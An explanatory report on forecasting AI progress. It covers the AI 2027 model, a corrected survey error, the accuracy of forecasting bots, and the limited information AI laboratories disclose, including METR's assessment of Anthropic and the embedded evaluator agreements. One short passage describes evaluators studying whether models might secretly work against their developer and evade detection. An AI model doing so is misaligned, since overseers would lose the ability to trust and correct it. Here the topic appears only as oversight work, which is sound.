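The AI Futures Project's next model forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model adds up the coding work done by people and AI, and calculates how much this speeds up research. Faster research produces better algorithms, which make AI more capable and so able to do more of the coding. The model takes growth in computing power and in the number of researchers as separate inputs. It produces dates for the Automated Coder and for later stages, up to AI far beyond human ability.

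At first the model used time horizons to set how capable an Automated Coder must be. In their update for the second quarter of 2026, the authors explained that nobody knew which horizon to use, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers), and now give uplift the most weight.

A simplified version of the uplift method is easy to reproduce. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as a corrected reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, that growth would take about 15 months.

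This method has a clearer end point than time horizons, but the forecast depends on information that outsiders can't collect. The growth rate comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, so if growing enthusiasm has inflated the answers, the forecast date will be too early.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident after noticing that methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the parameters for all three methods. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the forecast from his version of the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he reduced that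 to 60% to allow for what the model leaves out.

### Grading their own scenario

The authors also compare *AI 2027* with events as they happen. In the same update, they estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

They thought the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They had also written that the leading Chinese models would be about six months behind, which they considered roughly right. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not, as far as they knew, merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority. They also doubted that any American company's security had reached the level they had predicted. Their largest numerical error was about public concern, which had hardly increased in the survey they had chosen. Participants in the AI Digest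 survey made the same mistake for 2025.

This is more accountability than most forecasters offer, but the authors are grading their own predictions. The percentage depends on which predictions they include and how they average them. For this update, they dropped some older predictions about 2025 benchmarks and computing power, and left out one about China because they had too little data. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when *AI 2027* came out, which changes the starting point for measuring progress since. An outside judge might have made the same choices, but would have had less reason to favor choices that made the forecast look accurate.

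The forecasts have continued to change. The November 2026 forecast is that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff, a more demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Later events moved the date in the same direction as a bug in the original model had, but that doesn't show that the original model was right or that titotal's corrections made it worse. The corrected model would still have been a better starting point when the new evidence came in.

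### A survey question that meant something else

Readers can also find errors in simpler work. In November 2025, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its expert panel found the mistake described earlier. The reported 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress was a forecast of how many panellists would choose that description (*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*).

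The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert still expects one panellist in six to choose "rapid", because people will disagree about what they have seen. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 16.7%, or 23%. An expert with a very different view of AI could give the same answer, so nobody can recover the probability from the share alone.

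The institute quickly agreed with the reader that it should have said "best matching", since the panellists had to choose one of three descriptions even if none fitted well. The reader also complained that even the "slow" description included very capable AI, which left people who expected little progress without a suitable choice. The institute defended this design because it had not meant the question to capture extreme possibilities, and it trusted its panel to understand that the slow option also covered anything slower.

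The point about probabilities took longer to settle. After trying a few times to explain it, the reader asked titotal for help, partly because titotal was better known and had more mathematical training. The institute then changed its report and online summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". titotal later explained the problem in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

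The correction did not change the data or the panel's other forecasts. But the original sentence reported the kind of result that journalists and officials quote, and anyone who copied it before the correction may still be using it.

### Who does the checking

The institute and the AI Futures Project both published enough for a stranger to find their mistakes, and both made corrections, but they also depended on luck. A pseudonymous volunteer, titotal, examined the *AI 2027* model in their spare time after first hoping to ignore it, and had to work out several equations from the code because the published explanation left them out. By then almost a million people had visited the scenario's website. Settling the argument about the survey also required titotal.

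Sarma and colleagues say that AI forecasting lacks, among other things, independent validation of influential models. They want funders and research institutions to provide it routinely, with scrutiny comparable to what climate models and economic projections receive. Reviewers would challenge a model's main assumptions, show how its output changes with each input, and compare its earlier predictions with what happened. They would be independent of the companies whose future they were judging, and would work in several countries and kinds of institution so that the checking did not depend on one source of funding.

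Some of this has begun. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers published a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model, which lets anyone see which assumptions produce the forecast date. METR's review of its own time horizons is also a good example of sensitivity testing, although METR was again checking its own work.

Until such reviewers exist, forecasters can make the work easier for volunteers by publishing the exact question, the data, the code and the reason for each number they chose by judgement, and by showing the results for other reasonable choices. Running the model backwards takes little effort and would have exposed the *AI 2027* bug before publication. A small reward also helps. The AI Futures Project paid $1,000 in total for corrections that moved its median by more than two years.

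## Using AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster, or forecasting bot, is a program that uses language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to research a question and produce a probability. Forecasters who have no colleagues to consult can use one for a second opinion. In 2026 the best bots became roughly as good as top human forecasters on general questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast AI progress.

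### How an automated forecaster works

The 65 in-house bots that Metaculus ran in spring 2026 use the simplest design. Each one searches the internet for news and gives what it finds to a language model, with a prompt of about 30 lines. Before giving a probability, the model has to work out how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve no or yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model's answer can vary between attempts, so the bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the results.

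More elaborate systems divide up the research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for information on each, discards irrelevant or outdated results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

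Many developers also correct the bot's calibration. Suppose that events a bot gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time. One common correction raises the odds to a fixed power. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the power is about 1.64. This correction changes a forecast of 90% to about 97% and leaves 50% the same. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, describes using statistical corrections to counter language models' biases. A correction that works on elections may not work on AI benchmarks, where the bot could be overconfident instead of underconfident.

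For someone with no forecasting record, the main benefits of AI systems are speed and price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% and listed 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Commissioning human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

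The user still has to write a question that can be resolved and recognise when an answer means little. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes trying out Metaculus's Autocast, which accepts almost any question, by asking whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. An answer to that question means little because no bot has a track record on questions like it.

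### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters and the public. Half of its questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Scores run from 0% to 100%, and Epoch AI notes that an uninformed guess scores 50%.

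AI systems overtook the public first at forecasting. When the institute published *How well can large language models predict the future* in 2025, a reader noticed that nearly every leading model from six months earlier that could use tools beat the public's median forecast.

In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Cassi's system led the ranking, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The p-value for the difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that does not establish that the forecasters are equally good. Cassi's system was the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement.

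Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, explains what the market scores measure. All forecasters, human and AI, could see a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. The benchmark takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the market's on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The benchmark then adds the market's average score over the whole pool of questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, and rescales the total:

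(1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 ≈ 75.6

Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the same date. In April the superforecasters had led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8. Their score later fell, although they had made no new forecasts, because the market did worse on the newer questions, which raised the average in the formula and lowered everyone's score. AI did improve, since April's best system was slightly less accurate than the market price on the due date and Cassi's was more accurate.

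Most entries do not improve on the market price. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple testing. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own simple bots scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 70.9 by copying it. A bot's score on market questions may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on questions that no market covers, which include most of an outsider's detailed questions about AI.

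Other tests give conflicting results on whether AI forecasts add information to the market price. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system was less accurate than the market on a harder set of questions, but that combining the system's forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market alone. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found almost no such benefit from leading models. That preprint comes from a little-known group and has not been peer reviewed, so it deserves less weight. Both results could also be right, since a specialised system may do better than the model it runs on.

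### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

Metaculus compares bots with its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the platform. In spring 2026, ten Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the shared ones.

The score for a question that resolves yes is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bot team's probability and h is the professionals'. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column shows roughly how much less probability the bots gave to what happened, calculated from the average score.

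| Season | Bots' average score | Significant lead for professionals? | Bots' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no | 0.3% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest results. The two teams were practically indistinguishable, with a p-value of 0.935. The best individual professionals still have an edge, as four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

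In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that the bots often won by larger margins when they won. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small.

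AI systems reached parity with professional forecasters sooner than expected from a simple trend. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals in mid-2027. That projection was for ordinary models with a standard prompt, and the bots in the contest have better research procedures.

### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is an open competition between people and bots and lasts about four months. In spring 2026, people finished first and second, and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus users then put the chance that a bot would win the summer cup at 15%. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots took second and fifth place.

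Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone, and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that an outsider without much money can build a competitive forecaster, or that luck matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions, and probably both.

Cup results are weaker evidence than the contests with professionals. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the scoring rewards staying close to the answer for longest, which suits a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, calls such wins "more like exhibition results". Metaculus is running the autumn cup until 1 January 2027, so there are no final standings yet.

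### Objections to the comparisons

Developers often test a bot on past events because they get results immediately. But the model's training data may include the outcome, or its search may find an article from after the event. This leakage makes the bot look more accurate than it is. A calibration correction based on leaked answers would also push its real forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. *AIA Forecaster* reports matching the superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the test used questions that had already resolved, so the live contests are better evidence.

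Good Judgment, the most persistent critic of the parity claims, sells forecasts by professional superforecasters. It therefore has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI systems, but its arguments can be checked. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that people made once, in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone, although superforecasters usually do better when they work in teams and update their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

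This objection is right about ForecastBench but does not explain the results of Metaculus's contests, in which the professionals answered current questions and could talk to one another. Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that people led by a large margin, which was true until 2025 but not in 2026. The reader of the 2025 post pointed out that ForecastBench compares a single model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters. This part of the comparison is unfair to AI, because taking a median usually improves accuracy.

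Good Judgment also doubts that the questions are hard enough, since some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are close to database lookups. It also worries that models copy the market, because forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

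The objection about time horizons matters most for AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved when it was written were the shortest-range ones. Metaculus's contests and cups also cover only months. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks human judgement is still better over several years, but good bots have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

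### Questions about AI itself

Outsiders who want to forecast AI need to know how accurate bots are on that subject, and the main scoreboards don't show this. ForecastBench breaks down results by whether questions come from databases or markets, and Metaculus's spring analysis breaks them down by question format. Metaculus does include questions about AI, but one of its examples is whether OpenAI would file for a share listing by March 2026, which has little to do with AI's capabilities.

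The available evidence is discouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, and the misses, like those in the 2022 tournament, are not independent of one another.

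Bots may be making the same mistake as people. They usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which Metaculus's prompt explicitly encourages. This works well for most subjects but badly when the trend is exponential and the bot starts from "no change". Telling the bot to adopt a different outlook does not seem to help. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a bot asked to assume fast progress just raises all its AI estimates without working out the implications.

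Conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect the chance of an AI accident, are even harder for bots. Astral Codex Ten reports that bots did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in an earlier test by the institute, and that the institute is preparing a new test.

Anyone who plans to use an AI system for long-range forecasts of AI progress can first test it on short-range ones. They could ask it to predict next quarter's best score on twenty benchmarks, record the answers, and later compare their accuracy with that of a simple extension of each trend. If the system's predictions aren't more accurate, there is little reason to prefer its forecast for 2030.

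### Skill without private information

A bot can make up for its user's lack of forecasting skill, but not for their lack of access to the laboratories' private information. In the expected Brier score from earlier, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), it can reduce only the first term. Suppose public evidence supports a 40% chance that a laboratory will release a model this month. An unskilled outsider who forecasts 60% has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. A perfect bot would forecast 40% and remove the 0.04. The remaining 0.24 comes from uncertainty that the public evidence cannot resolve, whereas an employee who has seen the release date can score close to zero.

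Bots help with information that is public but hard to find. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A similar system could search building permits, financial filings and job advertisements for signs of what a laboratory is doing, work that used to require a research team. Mantic also gives its system paywalled data. None of these sources includes training results that a company has kept secret, so the bot has the same information lag as its user.

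Laboratory employees can use bots too, with internal documents added to the prompt and perhaps a model the public doesn't have. If everyone has access to similar forecasting skill, private information will account for more of the difference between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts.

### When everyone asks the same models

Many forecasting bots use the same few models, so their forecasts are not independent. In Metaculus's spring survey of developers, each of the ten highest-placed respondents had used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine had used GPT-5.4.

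If each of n forecasts has a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If ten bots each have a typical error of 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average forecast has a typical error of about 3.2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has an error of about 8.5 points, and adding a thousand more bots would barely reduce it. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten, though partly because most of the other bots were weaker. Some developers deliberately mix models. One open-source bot includes xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with those of the other models.

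Shared errors can also spread to the people and markets that outsiders use to check the bots' forecasts. Human superforecasters already use AI for research, so their median is becoming less independent of the bots. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen said that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets. Bots that read market prices would then be relying partly on other bots' forecasts, and a mistake in a popular model could look like a consensus. It is therefore safer to count all the bots that share a model as one forecaster when combining forecasts.

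Relying on a few models also means depending on the companies that make them. Google DeepMind and xAI enter ForecastBench themselves, and most independent bots run on a model from some frontier laboratory. Someone who asks a bot about OpenAI's revenue or the risk from its next model may get the answer from an OpenAI product. Training could unintentionally bias the model's forecasts in its maker's favour, and an accuracy score based on hundreds of unrelated questions would hardly show this. The laboratory can also change or withdraw the model, so a bot's record may not apply to the version available a few months later.

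A user can look for this kind of bias by asking models from different companies the same question, then asking it again with the laboratories' names swapped. If a model's probability changes and the evidence doesn't explain why, the user has a reason to distrust that model on that subject. The models could still share a bias even if their probabilities don't change, since they learn from much of the same text.

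## Getting more information out of the laboratories

Better methods and forecasting bots cannot supply facts that only the laboratories have. This lack of information is most serious for the automation of AI research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that evidence on such automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

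### Four facts that would change forecasts

Forecasts for the coming year would gain most from regular scores for models in internal deployment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, known outside the company as Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that once the internal models are included, one can no longer argue, as one could from released models alone, that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Internal scores would therefore help forecasters decide which trend to extend.

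Research uplift matters more for forecasts several years ahead. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A capability four years away at the old pace would arrive in two years at twice that pace, in just over three years at 1.3 times and in 16 months at three times. A forecaster who knew how much of the speedup came from AI could also judge whether it was likely to grow.

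Knowing how much computing power a laboratory devotes to research would help explain why progress speeds up. If the cause is faster growth in compute, progress should slow when spending on data centres does, but if AI is doing more of the research, progress could keep accelerating for some time after that. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders could not have established this from the company's total spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies also report the capital share of their research spending, which is roughly the part that goes on computers instead of people. A rising share would be a sign of automation, though it might only mean that the company is buying more chips.

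Learning about failed training attempts would change forecasts that depend on a particular method. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a new training method will produce rapid progress. A laboratory then seriously tries the method and fails. If such attempts fail 30% of the time when the method can work, and always fail when it can't, the forecaster should lower the probability to about 17% (0.12 / 0.72). An outsider who never hears of the attempt stays at 40%. Because such failures usually stay private, outsiders will tend to expect too much from fashionable methods.

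### What the existing channels deliver, and to whom

| Channel | What the public gets | What officials or evaluators get |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results, usually when a model comes out | Nothing extra |
| Anthropic's risk reports | A redacted account of risks, including those from some internal models | A fuller private version, for some reviewers |
| California's SB 53 | Safety procedures, a report on each new frontier model and, from 2027, a yearly anonymized summary of incidents | Incident reports, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
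| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety procedures and yearly reports by a new state office | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used in training | On request, training compute, model design and other technical documents |
| Whistleblower protections | Usually nothing | Employees' reports of serious danger or lawbreaking |
| Testing before release | A summary, if the evaluator may publish one | Early access to the model |

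Much of the most useful information goes only to officials. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, can demand the training compute of a general-purpose model, which Epoch AI has to estimate from limited evidence. But the office has to protect trade secrets, so an independent forecaster learns the figure only if the company also publishes it. The EU's rules also apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so a model kept for internal research may fall outside them.

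California's law covers laboratories' internal use of their models, and Buck cites the summaries they must send to the state's emergency office as a weak form of the transparency he would like. Officials who read these summaries could make better forecasts, but the public cannot see them. The yearly summary of incidents will be public, but people can learn little from a count of accidents about how capable the models are.

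Whistleblower protections are better suited to reports of misconduct than to reports of trends in AI progress. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. It does not protect an employee who tells a forecaster that the next model is surprisingly good. Talking to outsiders can be risky for employees even when the subject is safety. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

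Results from testing a model before release are made public, but often not before the release. METR published its summary of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, so forecasters got an independent opinion of the model but no advance notice of it.

### What Anthropic's risk reports left out

Risk reports are the closest thing the public has to regular news of internal models. Anthropic's August 2026 report included results for the unreleased Model 2. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But the report described the situation as of 15 July, about a month before publication, and Mowshowitz remarks that a month now seems like quite a while.

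The public version was also less informative than it needed to be. In it, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

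A reader of the public report's "not yet two" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It is hard to see how trade secrets could justify the less informative wording, since "about two" would give a rival no more help in achieving the same acceleration.

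The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

METR (2026) had found a different problem with Anthropic's previous report, from February, judging that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the case rested on a survey of staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. The report also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that readers could not examine. Outsiders can still learn from such a report, but should treat its overall judgement as the company's opinion, even when it comes with many pages of evaluations.

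### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index to show the public how much of its AI research Claude was doing. On this index, the share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported no work at AL5. The company noted in its post on the index that its own models had made the ratings.

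Outsiders cannot check the 26% figure because they cannot read the records. They would need to know whether Claude overrates its own contribution, whether Slack messages are representative of work that was not discussed there, and how a project with some AL3 and some AL4 parts is counted. Anthropic's incentives don't show whether the figure is more likely to be too high or too low, since a high figure supports its claim to investors that AI is speeding up its research, while a low one makes it easier to argue that its safety thresholds have not been crossed.

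Staff were already using AI heavily in February, so a rater that often mistook collaboration for leadership would have found more than 1% that month. If Anthropic used the same method in August, the error may still have been larger then, because more of the work was presumably near the boundary between the two. But a rise this large is unlikely to come from misrating alone.

The index also gives an upper bound on the speedup from work that Claude leads. Suppose the shares represent the time people would have needed, and Claude does its 26% instantly. Staff would still do the other 74%, so the same research would go at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with the rest, or from research that nobody would otherwise have done. The index therefore fits METR's estimate of a doubling only if the collaborative work has also become a good deal faster.

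Thomas Kwa, of METR, has tried a similar inference from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. If coding once took half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code, so engineers must be producing much more code for each result, or AI must have sped up the rest of their work too. Kwa says that this conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. This kind of reasoning can rule out some combinations of facts, but it usually leaves several possible.

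Extrapolating the index is much less safe. Another 25-point rise would bring the share to about 51% in February 2027. But the odds rose from 1:99 in February to 26:74 in August, and if they grew by the same factor again, the share would reach 92%. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish between these curves, or to tell whether the remaining work is harder to automate.

Anthropic released the index as one of three measurements, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), and intends to publish them regularly. Another covers how the company divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. That week may not be typical, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figures. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped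 a planned check of its division of compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusions.

An evaluator with access could check the automation index without publishing any Slack messages. It could draw 400 work records at random, rate them itself, and tell the public whether the company's figure was about right. If the true share were 26%, the evaluator's estimate would normally fall within about four percentage points of that.

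### What METR learned from inside Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the best example so far of what such access can add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

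The main measurement came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Forecasters should therefore be reluctant to apply Anthropic's factor to the whole industry.

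Access also helped METR judge weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered quickly and one person's productivity differs from the speed of a whole company. METR itself guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that figure very uncertain too.

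Mowshowitz writes that the assessment moved many people towards earlier dates for AI that can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because Anthropic had already been suggesting the same thing. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5. The companies' claims had been public for some time, so the assessment probably changed forecasts largely because someone independent had looked at the data.

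But readers have to take a lot on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only list what was missing and say whether its conclusions depended on it. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which was the closest the assessment came to information about failed approaches. METR reported seeing no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Without the evidence, a sceptical forecaster cannot tell which obstacles METR considered or why it dismissed them.

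### The embedded evaluators

That assessment was separate from the scheme Dario Amodei announced in his September essay. He pledged that Anthropic would place outside evaluators inside the company, give them access like an employee's, and let them publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access.

The promises soon conflicted with the companies' fear that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the article did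 not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator also drew criticism. It picked Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and agreed to pay for the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the laboratory they assess.

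Anthropic has since given six METR researchers something much closer to what Amodei described. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. METR can publish its assessments without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a biosafety organization, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's consent to publish.

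OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that they have much less access than an employee would. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack, and the company limits whom they can talk to.

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. It can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
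- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

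OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not do so because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its report. The three dismissed employees, who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, consider the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge and think it lets OpenAI hide what it wants.

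The OpenAI agreements are unlikely to tell forecasters much about progress, even if they work perfectly. All four concern whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would catch them, and none is designed to measure research uplift, the division of compute or the pace of progress. The agreement at Anthropic is more promising because METR has already measured acceleration there, and its researchers now have fewer restrictions on what they publish. Even thorough evidence from one laboratory, however, could give people the wrong impression of the others.

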